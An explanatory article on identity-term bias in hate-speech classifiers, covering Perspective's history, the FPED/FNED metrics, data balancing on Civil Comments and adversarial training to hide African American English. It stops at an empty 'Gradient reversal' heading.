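# Debiasing hate-speech detectors by removing target-group information from post representations

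## Hate-speech classifiers, post representations and how bias is measured

A hate-speech classifier is a program that estimates how likely a social media post is to be hateful. Platforms use these classifiers because human moderation is expensive and hard to scale, and it often damages moderators' mental health. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI all offer such moderation services. Software makes some or all of the moderation decisions on most major platforms, according to *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial services.

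Many hate-speech classifiers treat the name of a social group as evidence of hate. An early model from Jigsaw, a technology unit of Google, gave the sentence "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score, as Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) reported in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. Researchers call words such as "gay", "Muslim" and "woman" identity terms. Identity-term bias is a classifier's tendency to label a post differently because of the group it mentions, when the rest of the post does not justify the difference. One family of remedies removes information about the group from the numbers the classifier uses to label the post.

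### From post to verdict

Software first splits a post, such as "I am a gay man", into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The encoder, the part of the model that turns text into numbers, then converts the tokens into a post representation, a fixed-length list of numbers also called a vector or an embedding. A common encoder is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, whose base version produces 768 numbers for a post. The numbers carry information in combination, and no single number has an agreed meaning. Posts with similar content tend to get similar lists.

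A classifier then turns the representation into a score between 0 and 1. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and squeezes the total into that range:

ŷ = σ(w · s + b)

Here s is the post representation, w the list of weights, b a constant, σ the squeezing function and ŷ the score. The classifier's only input is s, so any information about the post that is missing from s cannot affect ŷ. A threshold then turns the score into a verdict. With a threshold of 0.5, the system flags a post that scores 0.62 but not one that scores 0.41.

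Whoever runs a classifier chooses its threshold, and that choice matters a good deal. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, retested nine detectors and tuned each threshold to maximise F1, an accuracy measure that rewards catching hateful posts and penalises false alarms. At its tuned threshold, Perspective, Jigsaw's public toxicity scorer, correctly flagged 87 hateful posts about gay people but also flagged 508 harmless ones, including one that began "Gay people are awesome, and I wouldn't want to be straight". The original study's results did not show this surge in false alarms, and Becker and colleagues attribute it to their own thresholds. That is probably only part of the explanation, because a threshold can expose a problem with one group only if the classifier already scores posts about that group differently from posts about others.

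Perspective's last day will be December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, describe it as the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement in research.

Developers set the weights by training the model on posts that people have labeled hateful or harmless. A training program runs the posts through the model and computes a loss for each, commonly −log ŷ for a hateful post and −log(1 − ŷ) for a harmless one. The loss is large when the score is far from the label. The program then adjusts the weights slightly, usually including those in the encoder, to reduce the loss, and repeats this over several passes through the data.

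This procedure does not distinguish a good reason for a label from a coincidence. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) point out in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* that systems without constraints often learn the simplest associations that predict the labels. If hateful training posts mention gay people more often than harmless ones do, as they did in Jigsaw's data, raising the score of every post that mentions gay people lowers the loss. A pattern like this, which predicts the label in the training data but isn't what makes a post hateful, is called a spurious correlation.

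Many of the labels record toxicity rather than hate speech. Dixon and colleagues' raters marked a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) defines hate speech more narrowly, as abusive language that attacks protected or identifiable social groups. "Learn to read, you idiot" is toxic but attacks no such group. Wang and colleagues still train and test on toxicity labels, as much of the field does, because the large public datasets carry those labels. Results reported for hate speech may therefore partly reflect how classifiers handle ordinary rudeness.

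### What it means for a group to be "in" a representation

A person can't tell from the 768 numbers in a representation whether the post mentions gay people, so researchers train a second classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of the post from its representation. Here the property is the target, meaning the social group that a post mentions or attacks. A neutral mention counts, so the target of "I am a gay man" is gay people, even though the post attacks nobody.

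Researchers freeze the encoder, compute representations for a set of posts whose targets they know, train the probe on some of them, and test it on the rest. If the probe predicts the right group much more often than guessing would, the representation contains information about the target. For example, if 40% of the posts mention women, a probe that always predicts "women" is right 40% of the time, so an accuracy of 45% suggests very little information and 90% suggests a lot. Target information that a probe can still recover after someone has tried to remove it is called leakage.

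A linear probe uses a weighted sum, like the simple classifier above, while a nonlinear probe adds one or more layers and can detect more complex patterns. The experiments in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021), for example, use two-layer networks and train each chosen probe five times from different starting weights. If a linear probe fails, that shows only that no weighted sum recovers the group. A nonlinear probe or a hate-speech classifier with several layers may still recover it from the same representation.

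*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes an experiment in which Hewitt and Liang trained probes on randomised labels, which a probe could get right only by memorising them. Nonlinear probes tended to do well on this task too, so their usual success may partly reflect memorisation rather than information in the representation.

A successful probe also does not show that the original classifier uses the information the probe found. Belinkov describes a test of this by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy. They trained models on data in which every example had the same value of some property, so the property could not help with the task, yet probes could sometimes recover it from the models. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still warns that probing alone does not show that a model's decisions depend on the information. A hate-speech classifier can therefore encode the target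 group in its representations and still treat all groups alike. A drop in a probe's accuracy also does not by itself make the classifier's decisions fairer, so fairness has to be checked by examining the classifier's errors.

### The group mentioned and the group of the author

A hate-speech classifier can be biased by who a post is about (target bias) or who wrote it (author bias). The best-known author bias is against African-American English, a dialect whose surface features correlate with hate-speech labels in common training sets. A harmless post about the weather written in this dialect can get a high score because of its grammar and spelling, even if it mentions no social group. A classifier shows target bias when it scores "I am a gay man" higher than "I am a tall man", regardless of who wrote the sentence.

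To measure author bias, researchers need to know or infer something about the writers. For example, *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias in Hate Speech* (2020) compares error rates between groups of users, such as white and nonwhite authors. Target bias can be measured from the text alone. Dixon and colleagues chose to work on identity terms partly because moderation systems commonly have no demographic information about their users.

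In practice the two biases overlap. People often write about groups they belong to, and some reclaim slurs against their own group as terms of pride. A classifier that flags such a post misjudges both the target and the author, and removing information about one may leave information about the other in place.

### Two kinds of error and who bears them

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of hateful posts that it misses. The two rates are calculated over different sets of posts, so a classifier can do well on one and badly on the other.

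When the false positive rate is high for posts about a group, people who discuss that group, many of them members, have legitimate posts removed. When the false negative rate is high, attacks on the group stay online and its members lack the protection that others get. Hartmann and colleagues call these outcomes over-moderation and under-moderation. Their audit of commercial services, which used five million queries, found that one community can suffer both. The services wrongly flagged harmless content about LGBTQIA+ people and missed implicit hate against them, which uses coded language instead of slurs.

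How much harm a classifier's errors do, and to whom, depends on how a site uses its scores. Dixon and colleagues imagine a classifier that gives inflated scores to comments containing the word "gay". If the site deletes high-scoring comments, people will find it hard to discuss topics where the word naturally comes up. If moderators instead check every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments containing "gay" are published first and everyone else has to wait.

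### Equality differences

The most common summary of target bias comes from the same paper by Dixon and colleagues. It takes the gap between each group's error rate and the overall error rate, ignores the sign, and adds the gaps up. For false positives this gives the false positive equality difference, for false negatives the false negative equality difference:

FPED = Σₜ |FPR − FPR(t)|

FNED = Σₜ |FNR − FNR(t)|

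The sum runs over all groups t, and FPR(t) is the false positive rate on posts that mention group t. A sum of zero means that every group has the same false positive rate.

Suppose a test set holds 1,600 harmless posts, of which 100 mention gay people and 1,500 mention Christians. The classifier flags 20 of the posts about gay people, a rate of 20%, and 60 of the posts about Christians, a rate of 4%. Overall it flags 80 of the 1,600 posts, or 5%. The two groups' rates differ from the overall rate by 15 points and 1 point, so FPED, the sum of these gaps, is 16 points. The overall rate is low only because most of the posts in the test set are about Christians.

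*C2PO* (2025), a study of bias in large language models, still calls these measures widely used and adds the two together into a single figure for total bias. Each measure is a sum over groups, so raw values from datasets with different numbers of groups are not comparable, and some later work divides by the number of groups. The measures also don't account for accuracy. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) gives the extreme case of a useless model that returns the same verdict for every post and therefore scores a perfect zero on both measures.

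Measuring bias requires comparing both false positive and false negative rates across groups. Wang and colleagues trained BERT on Civil Comments, a large public collection of online comments, and compared its error rates on comments about Black people and comments about white people. The false positive rates differed by only half a percentage point, but the false negative rates differed by 10 points, so the model would have seemed fair if they had compared only false positives.

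The choice of threshold matters here as well, because error rates can't be calculated without one. For each model, Dixon and colleagues used the threshold that made the false positive and false negative rates equal on a general test set. Borkan and colleagues warn that a different choice can change the result drastically, and they prefer measures calculated directly from the scores. They start with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmless post scores lower than a randomly chosen toxic one. An AUC of 1 means that every toxic post scores higher than every harmless one, and 0.5 is what guessing would give.

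AUC can hide bias when it is computed separately for each group. Dixon and colleagues simulated a model that gave inflated scores to every comment containing the word "short", toxic or not. AUC was high (0.93) within each of three groups of comments, because the model ranked comments well inside each group. It fell to 0.79 on the pooled comments, because harmless comments with "short" scored higher than toxic comments from the other groups. Borkan and colleagues therefore compare across groups, for instance by comparing harmless posts that mention a group with toxic posts that do not.

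A gap in error rates between groups can also come from the test posts. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that GLM, a large language model, wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of the 13 false positives behind the 10.4% were reclaimed slurs, which the test included for only some groups. When the wording was the same for each group, differences in false positives shrank towards zero, while differences in false negatives largely remained. An equality difference measured on posts without such controls therefore reflects both the classifier's bias and any other differences between the posts about each group.

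One way around this is to change only the identity term in a post and measure how much the score changes. This tests individual fairness, the idea that similar cases deserve similar treatment, whereas FPED and FNED test fairness between groups. A method can improve one kind of fairness and worsen the other, so a claim that it "reduces bias" means little unless we know which measure it refers to. When Wang and colleagues trained BERT on comments with swapped identity terms, the average shift in score after a change of race fell from 3.2 points to 0.5, but the gap in false negative rates grew from 10 points to 18, and the gap in false positive rates from 0.5 to 5.9.

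### Why remove the group at all

This literature often uses two standards of group fairness. Demographic parity holds when the classifier flags the same share of posts for every group, regardless of the labels. Equalised odds holds when the false positive rate and the false negative rate are each the same for every group. *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion* (2024) states that FPED and FNED are both zero only under equalised odds.

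Equalised odds and demographic parity conflict when groups differ in their base rate, the share of posts mentioning a group that are labelled toxic. Suppose 30% of a dataset's posts about gay people are labelled toxic, and 5% of its posts about Christians are. A perfect classifier flags exactly those posts. It satisfies equalised odds because it makes no errors, but it badly violates demographic parity.

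The argument for removing target-group information is that a classifier cannot use the mention of a group as evidence of hate if it cannot detect which group a post mentions. Chen, Risius and colleagues (2024), in *Hate Speech Detection with Generalizable Target-aware Fairness*, link this to the principle of "fairness through unawareness", and want the classification to depend on how people are discussed instead of who they are.

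Deleting identity terms from a post doesn't remove all the information about the target group, because other words can also indicate the group. A post about Ramadan and the local mosque is recognisably about Muslims without the word "Muslim", and an encoder that has learned the association will encode the group in the representation. This is why some methods try to remove the information from the representation, which combines direct mentions and indirect clues.

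If removal succeeds completely, the representation is statistically independent of the target group. The score is then independent of the group too, because it is computed only from the representation, so the classifier flags posts about every group at the same rate. This is called demographic parity, and it does not guarantee equal error rates. Given the base rates above, a classifier that flags equal shares of posts about gay people and about Christians must misclassify some posts about at least one of the two groups.

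Another difficulty is that the target's identity plays a key role in defining hate speech, as Hartmann and colleagues note. "Send them all back where they came from" is hateful when said about immigrants but harmless when said about faulty phones. A method that hides only which group a post mentions could in principle preserve this difference, but one that also hides whether the post mentions a group at all would lose it.

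## Jigsaw's toxicity model: how identity terms came to signal toxicity

In 2017 Wired magazine ranked American places by how toxic their online commenters were, and Vermont came out worst. The scores came from Perspective, which Jigsaw had released earlier that year. Jessamyn West, a librarian in Vermont, typed sentences into the tool and found that calling oneself black or gay raised the score. Engadget's *Google’s comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* (2017) reports further tests, in which "I am a gay black woman" scored 87%, while "I am a man" was among the least toxic phrases. Not every odd score involved identity. "People will die if they kill Obamacare" scored 95%, presumably because of "die" and "kill".

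Citing a person familiar with Jigsaw, Roberts (2017) reports in *Google’s Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias* that comments with phrases like "I am a gay black woman" very often also contain swear words or other offensive language. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a teaching page for developers, Jigsaw's team had already audited the raters' labels for accuracy, so mistaken labels were apparently not the main problem. After users found the false positives, a second audit revealed that most training comments with identity terms for race, religion and gender carried a toxic label. This imbalance can arise even when raters judge every comment correctly.

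### How much the word "gay" predicts

Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw published figures that let us check this. They trained their model on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles and each other's work, and held back another 31,866 for testing. Raters had labelled 9.6% of the test comments toxic. The researchers then listed 51 identity terms and counted how often each occurred. "Gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but 0.5% of all comments.

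These numbers don't yet answer the question that matters to a classifier, which is how likely a comment is to be toxic given that it contains "gay". Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

P(toxic | gay) = P(gay | toxic) × P(toxic) / P(gay) = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

So a program given only this word should estimate the chance of toxicity at about 58%, six times the average. The same calculation gives very different results for other terms. The last column is approximate because the published frequencies are rounded.

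| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Implied chance that a comment with the term is toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| transgender | 0.04% | 0.02% | 19% |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
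| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

"Gay" is the only term that appears in more toxic than non-toxic comments. Google's statement that most comments with identity terms were labelled toxic is therefore too strong for this dataset, unless the audit also covered other data. The other terms can still help a classifier if their presence changes the odds that a comment is labelled toxic.

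The classifier learns this association because it lowers the training loss. Suppose there are 10,000 comments with the frequencies above. About 50 contain "gay", of which 29 are toxic and 21 harmless. A classifier that ignores the word and has no other information gives each of them the average score of 0.096. Its loss is −log 0.096 ≈ 2.34 on each toxic comment and −log 0.904 ≈ 0.10 on each harmless one, or about 70 in total. If it instead scores every comment with "gay" at 0.58, the total drops to about 34. The loss on each harmless comment rises from 0.10 to 0.87, but the loss on the toxic ones falls by much more, so training pushes the weights toward the higher score for all 50 comments, including the 21 harmless ones.

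A real classifier also sees the rest of the comment, and could learn that "gay" in a sentence about a film festival is harmless. Dixon and colleagues used a convolutional network, a model that looks for patterns in short runs of words, and they note that such models can pick up context. With too few examples, though, the model may not learn to do so. The paper's frequencies imply that only about 26 of the 127,820 training comments contain "transgender". In its slides, Jigsaw reports that an untreated model gave "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" a toxicity score of 0.82 and a plain definition of the word "Muslim" a score of 0.46.

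### Balancing the data

This bias is hard to measure with ordinary test comments because few of them contain any given term. Dixon and colleagues therefore wrote sentence templates and inserted each identity term in turn. "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" counts as harmless, and "[term] people are gross and universally terrible" counts as toxic. This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Because every term appears in the same contexts, any difference in error rates between terms must come from the model.

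To correct this, the researchers added non-toxic text. For each over-represented term, they added passages from Wikipedia articles that contain it until the toxic share of comments with that term matched the overall share. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a comment is toxic is then 9.6% with or without the word, so the word alone no longer predicts toxicity. They did this separately for comments of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short and their network was sensitive to length. The new text didn't need labeling because they assumed that encyclopedia articles are not toxic, and raters who checked 1,000 passages agreed in 99.5% of cases.

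The researchers added 4,620 passages in total, less than 4% of the training set. Based on the rounded frequencies, and ignoring length, "gay" alone would require roughly 3,200 of them. To check that the effect did not come simply from adding Wikipedia text, the researchers also trained a control model with 4,620 randomly chosen passages. They trained each version ten times.

| Measure | Original data | Random passages added | Balanced data |
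|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, ordinary test comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC, template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| FPED | 74.1 | 77.7 | 52.9 |
| FNED | 36.7 | 36.9 | 30.7 |

Balancing cut FPED by 29% and FNED by 16%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary comments. The reported FPED values look too high for a single model, since the sum over 51 terms can't exceed 51 when no gap is larger than 1. They probably add up all ten training runs. If so, the average gap between a term's false positive rate and the overall rate fell from about 15 percentage points to 10, which is an improvement but leaves most of the bias in place. The smaller change in false negatives is unsurprising, since the researchers added only harmless text.

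The method also depends on someone listing the right words. It can do nothing about a term missing from the list, or about a comment that refers to a group without naming it.

### Civil Comments

Real comments are more complex than template sentences. In 2019 Jigsaw released a much larger test set based on about 1.8 million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform for news sites that had closed in 2017. Around ten raters judged each comment, and researchers usually call a comment toxic if at least half of them did. For some 450,000 comments, raters also marked which genders, religions, races, sexual orientations and disabilities the comment mentioned. Their labels capture phrases such as "same-sex marriage" that a word list would miss. Borkan and colleagues note that they used earlier models to preselect some of these comments, so that raters would see enough mentions of identity.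 The comments with identity labels are therefore not a random sample of the platform's comments.

Toxicity rates differ widely by group:

| Comments that mention | Number | Labelled toxic |
|---|---|---|
| (all comments) | 1,804,875 | 8.0% |
| women | 53,429 | 13.7% |
| men | 44,484 | 15.0% |
| transgender people | 2,499 | 21.3% |
| heterosexual people | 1,291 | 22.8% |
| gay and lesbian people | 10,997 | 28.4% |

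Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2020) found in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* that 14.9% of comments that mention any identity are toxic, against 6.8% of those that mention none. The high rate for comments that mention heterosexual people suggests that the topic matters as well as the group, since people presumably write "heterosexual" mostly in arguments about sexuality. Even among comments that mention gay and lesbian people, the group with the highest rate here, more than 70% are not toxic.

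Much of the later debiasing research uses this dataset, often in the version from *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks that test models on data that differs from their training data. That version reduces the identity labels to eight: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White.

Borkan and colleagues used the data to compare Perspective before and after Jigsaw applied the balancing remedy. They computed three versions of AUC for each group. Subgroup AUC uses only comments that mention the group, and is low when the model separates toxic from harmless ones poorly. BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares harmless comments that mention the group with toxic comments that don't, and a low value means false positives. BNSP AUC compares toxic comments that mention the group with harmless comments that don't, and a low value means false negatives.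 All three measure only ranking errors, so the researchers added the average equality gap to catch smaller shifts. It compares the scores of comments with the same label inside and outside the group. The gap runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and 0 means that neither set tends to score higher.

On template sentences, the old version of Perspective had a BPSN AUC of 0.57 for "gay" and 0.43 for "homosexual". The second figure means that a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" scored higher than a toxic sentence about another group more often than not. Subgroup AUC was 0.98 for both words, so the model nearly always ranked toxic sentences containing either word above harmless ones containing the same word, but it scored all of them too high. After balancing, BPSN AUC rose to 0.84 for "gay" and 0.91 for "homosexual".

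The equality gap, however, barely moved for harmless sentences with "gay", from 0.48 to 0.47, so such a sentence still outscored a harmless sentence about another group roughly 97% of the time. Balancing had reduced the shift but not eliminated it. On real comments, scores improved for those under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added most of its new text, but changed little across comments of all lengths. Scores did not improve for groups for which Jigsaw had added no text, such as Black and Asian people.

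"Bisexual" and "heterosexual" are rarer in toxic Wikipedia comments than in comments overall, yet the old Perspective scored harmless sentences with either word clearly too high (equality gaps of 0.35 and 0.37). Perspective may have learned this from other training data, or the two words may have representations close to that of "gay", so that what the model learned about one word affected how it scored the others. If the second explanation is right, counting words one at a time will miss part of the problem. After the remedy, the gap for "bisexual" was slightly larger, at 0.41.

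### Collection, labels or the encoder

A classifier could learn to associate identity terms with toxicity from the selection of training posts, from the way annotators labeled them, or from an encoder that had already learned the association from other text. The evidence is strongest for the selection of posts.

*Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) describes how the Wikipedia project gathered its comments. Raters found personal attacks in only 0.9% of a random sample of 37,611 comments, too few to train on. The researchers therefore added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five comments around each block, and 16.9% of these were attacks. Dixon and colleagues' toxicity data come from the same project, and 9.6% of those comments are toxic, which suggests similar enrichment, although toxicity is a broader category than personal attack.

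Enrichment changes the Bayes calculation a lot. If only 0.9% of comments were toxic, and "gay" still appeared in 3% of toxic comments and about 0.23% of harmless ones, a comment containing "gay" would have about a 10% chance of being toxic instead of 58%. The word would still be 13 times as common in toxic comments, because people do use it in attacks, and no sampling scheme will change that. But far fewer harmless comments would score above a threshold of 0.5.

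This is also why the share of toxic comments in the balanced data matters. Reichert and colleagues built a training set with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, with and without identity terms, so half of it was toxic. Training on it raised their two-layer network's false positive rate from 3% to 11% on comments with identity terms and from 1% to 6% on other comments. The ratio between the two rates fell, but the gap grew from about 2 to 5 percentage points.

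Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023), in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, tested both kinds of balancing on Jigsaw's data with BERT and two similar encoders. Adding synthetic toxic comments until about half of each group's comments were toxic lowered accuracy and had inconsistent effects on fairness. Copying each comment with the group swapped for another worked better. This put all groups in the same contexts and kept the toxic share between 10% and 20%. For BERT, the gap between religious groups in the share of toxic comments caught fell from 6.3 points to 1.1, but the gap between racial groups grew from 0.2 points to 1.9. AUC rose slightly. The researchers built their test set with the same swapping procedure, which probably makes the method look better than it is.

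Elsafoury and colleagues could not test the effect of the labellers, because Jigsaw's data contain no information about them. Other experiments show that ratings depend on who does the rating, but their results differ in direction. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) compared LGBTQ and African American raters with a control pool, and found strong disagreement about toxicity on more than 12% of comments. These comments mentioned identities more often than those on which the pools agreed. Where LGBTQ raters and the control pool disagreed strongly, the control pool called more comments toxic, 6.6% against 5.3%. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), LGBTQ+ participants had 1.64 times the odds of calling a comment toxic. The two studies used different comments and questions, so both results may hold. Neither shows that raters marked harmless mentions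 of gay people as toxic, which would have to be true for labelling to explain Jigsaw's problem. The evidence is different for African American English, where labelling bias is more directly suspected.

A classifier can clearly learn to associate identity terms with toxicity without much help from a pretrained encoder. In *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset*, Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues (2023) trained 16 models on the same comments. All of them tended to confuse harmless comments about a group with toxic comments about other things. The BERT models, pretrained on huge amounts of general text, did so less than convolutional networks that started with only pretrained word vectors. The BERT models' combined BPSN AUCs, where higher scores mean less of this confusion, were between 0.87 and 0.90, while the weakest convolutional network reached 0.79.

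Removing bias from the encoder before fine-tuning does not seem to help much either. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) found that reducing bias in a pretrained model may not help after the model is fine-tuned on a task, and that curating the task's own data is more promising. Elsafoury and colleagues mostly agree. They found that removing gender, racial or religious bias from encoders before fine-tuning usually brought no improvement for the corresponding groups. In an earlier experiment, described in *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020), debiasing the encoder did reduce bias in a hate-speech classifier, though less effectively than debiasing the classifier directly.

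Steed and colleagues report that simple changes to how often words occur together in the task data are ineffective when a model is already pretrained, which complicates the case for balancing. Dixon and colleagues' remedy is roughly this kind of change, and they tested it on a small convolutional network. The swapped comments that helped BERT may have worked because they put every group into every context, which changes more than word counts. The choice of training comments still seems to cause most of the bias, and pretraining makes it harder to repair by adjusting frequencies alone.

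### Perspective and its closure

Perspective grew out of this work. The free service came to cover 18 languages and at its peak handled 500 million requests a day, including some from the New York Times comment system. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February, ahead of the shutdown at the end of 2026. It says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. It offers users no direct help with moving to another system.

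Hartmann and colleagues, in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for other detectors, 50 to measure toxicity in studies of online discussion, 61 to evaluate the output of language models, and 29 to filter the training text for such models. Filtering can pass on the identity-term problem. If Perspective flags harmless text about gay people, filtering removes that text from the training data, and a later check with Perspective will not reveal the gap.

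In their account, research mainly loses the ability to check old results. This was already difficult because Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing each change. When other researchers used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a popular set of test prompts for language models, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. The ranking of 37 language models on another benchmark also changed. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to rescore texts with the model. To limit the loss, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, and they ask Jigsaw to publish its model versions and annotation guidelines.

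They also argue that outsiders could measure Perspective's biases but never explain them. Jigsaw did not document who its annotators were. Its annotation scheme let raters mark a comment as toxic for rudeness alone, while the public definition also required that the comment be likely to drive people away. Outsiders therefore cannot determine how much the labels contributed to the service's errors about particular groups.

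The datasets remain public, and developers have used them to train other tools. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on the comments Jigsaw released for its three public competitions, and its developers warn of bias against "already vulnerable minority groups".

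## Adversarial training that hides a writer's dialect

Balancing the training data left most of Jigsaw's bias in place and helped only with words someone had listed. Adversarial training instead changes the post representation. A second classifier, the adversary, learns to predict an attribute from the representation, and training adjusts the encoder until the adversary predicts it poorly. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) was the first well-known use of this method on hate speech.

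Xia and colleagues used adversarial training to hide the writer's dialect, specifically whether a tweet is in African American English (AAE). They built on work by Sap and colleagues, who found that annotators tend to mark harmless AAE tweets as abusive, but not when the instructions draw their attention to dialect and race. Classifiers trained on such labels wrongly flagged up to 46% of harmless AAE text. Without adversarial training, Xia and colleagues' own model labeled a tweet that begins "I am hungry and I am dirty as hell bruh" as abusive.

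### Tweets with two labels

The method needs a toxicity label and a dialect label for every training tweet. Xia and colleagues knew of no dataset with both, so they added dialect labels to two existing toxicity datasets.

Xia and colleagues used two datasets. One came from *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, for which Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018) gathered 32 million tweets from Twitter's public stream over eleven days in 2017. Crowdworkers labelled 80,000 of them as abusive, hateful, spam or normal, with five judgments per tweet. Because abuse is rare in a random sample, Founta and colleagues drew an eighth of the tweets from a boosted pool, in which every tweet had strongly negative wording and at least one offensive word. Xia and colleagues used a version with about 100,000 tweets. Their other dataset, by Davidson and colleagues, has 25,000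 tweets labelled hateful, offensive or neither. All of these contain words from a hate-speech lexicon, and 77% are labelled offensive.

The dialect labels came from a model by Blodgett and colleagues, which uses a tweet's words to estimate the probability that it is in AAE. Xia and colleagues labeled a tweet as AAE if that probability was at least 80%. The labels are therefore a model's predictions, and nobody asked the writers which dialect they were using.

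For a further test, they took 20,000 tweets that Blodgett and colleagues had linked to African American users and assumed that all of them were harmless. To check this assumption, they searched for 20 hate-speech words. About 2% of these tweets contained one, compared with about 20% in the toxicity datasets.

### The alternating schedule

The system has three parts. The encoder H is a small recurrent network that reads the tweet x word by word in both directions and produces the representation H(x). The toxicity classifier C and the adversary D are two-layer networks that take H(x) as input. C predicts the toxicity label y, and D predicts the dialect label z, which is 1 for AAE and 0 otherwise.

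Training starts without the adversary. The program adjusts H and C to reduce the ordinary toxicity loss L(C(H(x)), y) until it stops improving. At this point the encoder should hold everything that helps predict toxicity, including signs of dialect. The program then alternates between two steps:

Adversary step: adjust D to minimise L(D(H(x)), z)

Encoder step: adjust H and C to minimise α · L(C(H(x)), y) + (1 − α) · L(D(H(x)), 0.5)

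Training alternates between two steps. The adversary step trains D to recognise AAE as well as it can while the encoder stays fixed. The encoder step holds D fixed and changes the encoder so that D's output moves towards 0.5, a random guess. Each step lasts two passes through the data, and training repeats the pair ten times. Xia and colleagues adapted this schedule from *Topics to Avoid* (2019), which used it to hide a document's topic from a text classifier, and added the weight α.

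The target for the adversary's output is 0.5 because an adversary that is reliably wrong still reveals the dialect to anyone who reverses its answers. With the usual logarithmic loss, the encoder's loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the adversary outputs 0.5. For an AAE tweet, the loss is 1.20 whether the adversary outputs 0.9, which is correct, or 0.1, which is wrong.

Xia and colleagues set α to 0.05, which gives hiding the dialect 19 times as much weight as detecting toxicity. A large α led to overfitting and a sharp drop in toxicity accuracy on validation tweets. With α near zero, accuracy fell on the training tweets too.

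### Fewer false alarms on one dataset, more on the other

For both the untreated and the adversarial model, Xia and colleagues kept the version with the lowest false positive rate on validation data. All figures in the table are percentages, and F1 is an average over the label categories.

| Measure | Founta data, before | Founta data, after | Davidson data, before | Davidson data, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
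| Accuracy | 81.2 | 80.3 | 91.9 | 90.7 |
| F1 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| AAE test tweets wrongly called abusive or offensive | 20.9 | 17.7 | 38.3 | 42.6 |
| AAE test tweets wrongly called hateful | 3.2 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Blodgett tweets wrongly called abusive or offensive | 16.4 | 14.3 | 23.7 | 24.3 |
| Blodgett tweets wrongly called hateful | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

On the Founta data, the method removed about one in six of the false "abusive" verdicts on AAE test tweets and lowered accuracy by one point. The gain is real but modest, and how much fairer the model became is hard to tell because Xia and colleagues give no false positive rates for tweets in other dialects. A model that flagged fewer tweets of every kind would show the same drop in false positives on AAE tweets.

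On the Davidson data, every false positive rate went up. Xia and colleagues point out that 97% of the AAE tweets in that test set are labelled toxic, which leaves only 49 harmless ones. Each of those tweets changes the rate by about two percentage points, so the rise from 38.3% to 42.6% amounts to about two tweets. But the rates also rose on the 20,000 Blodgett tweets, where chance is a much less likely explanation. The training data probably played a part. If nearly all AAE tweets are labelled toxic, dialect is an excellent predictor of the label, and the encoder cannot hide it without losing information that reduces the toxicity loss. In the Founta test set, 71% of AAE tweets were labelled toxic, which is still very high.

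The adversary's accuracy on validation tweets fell by 2 to 10 points during training. After six to eight passes through the data, toxicity accuracy also dropped sharply, and Xia and colleagues conclude that dialect cannot be removed completely without harming detection. Using several adversaries at once made dialect harder to predict but did not reliably lower the false positive rate.

### Gradient reversal

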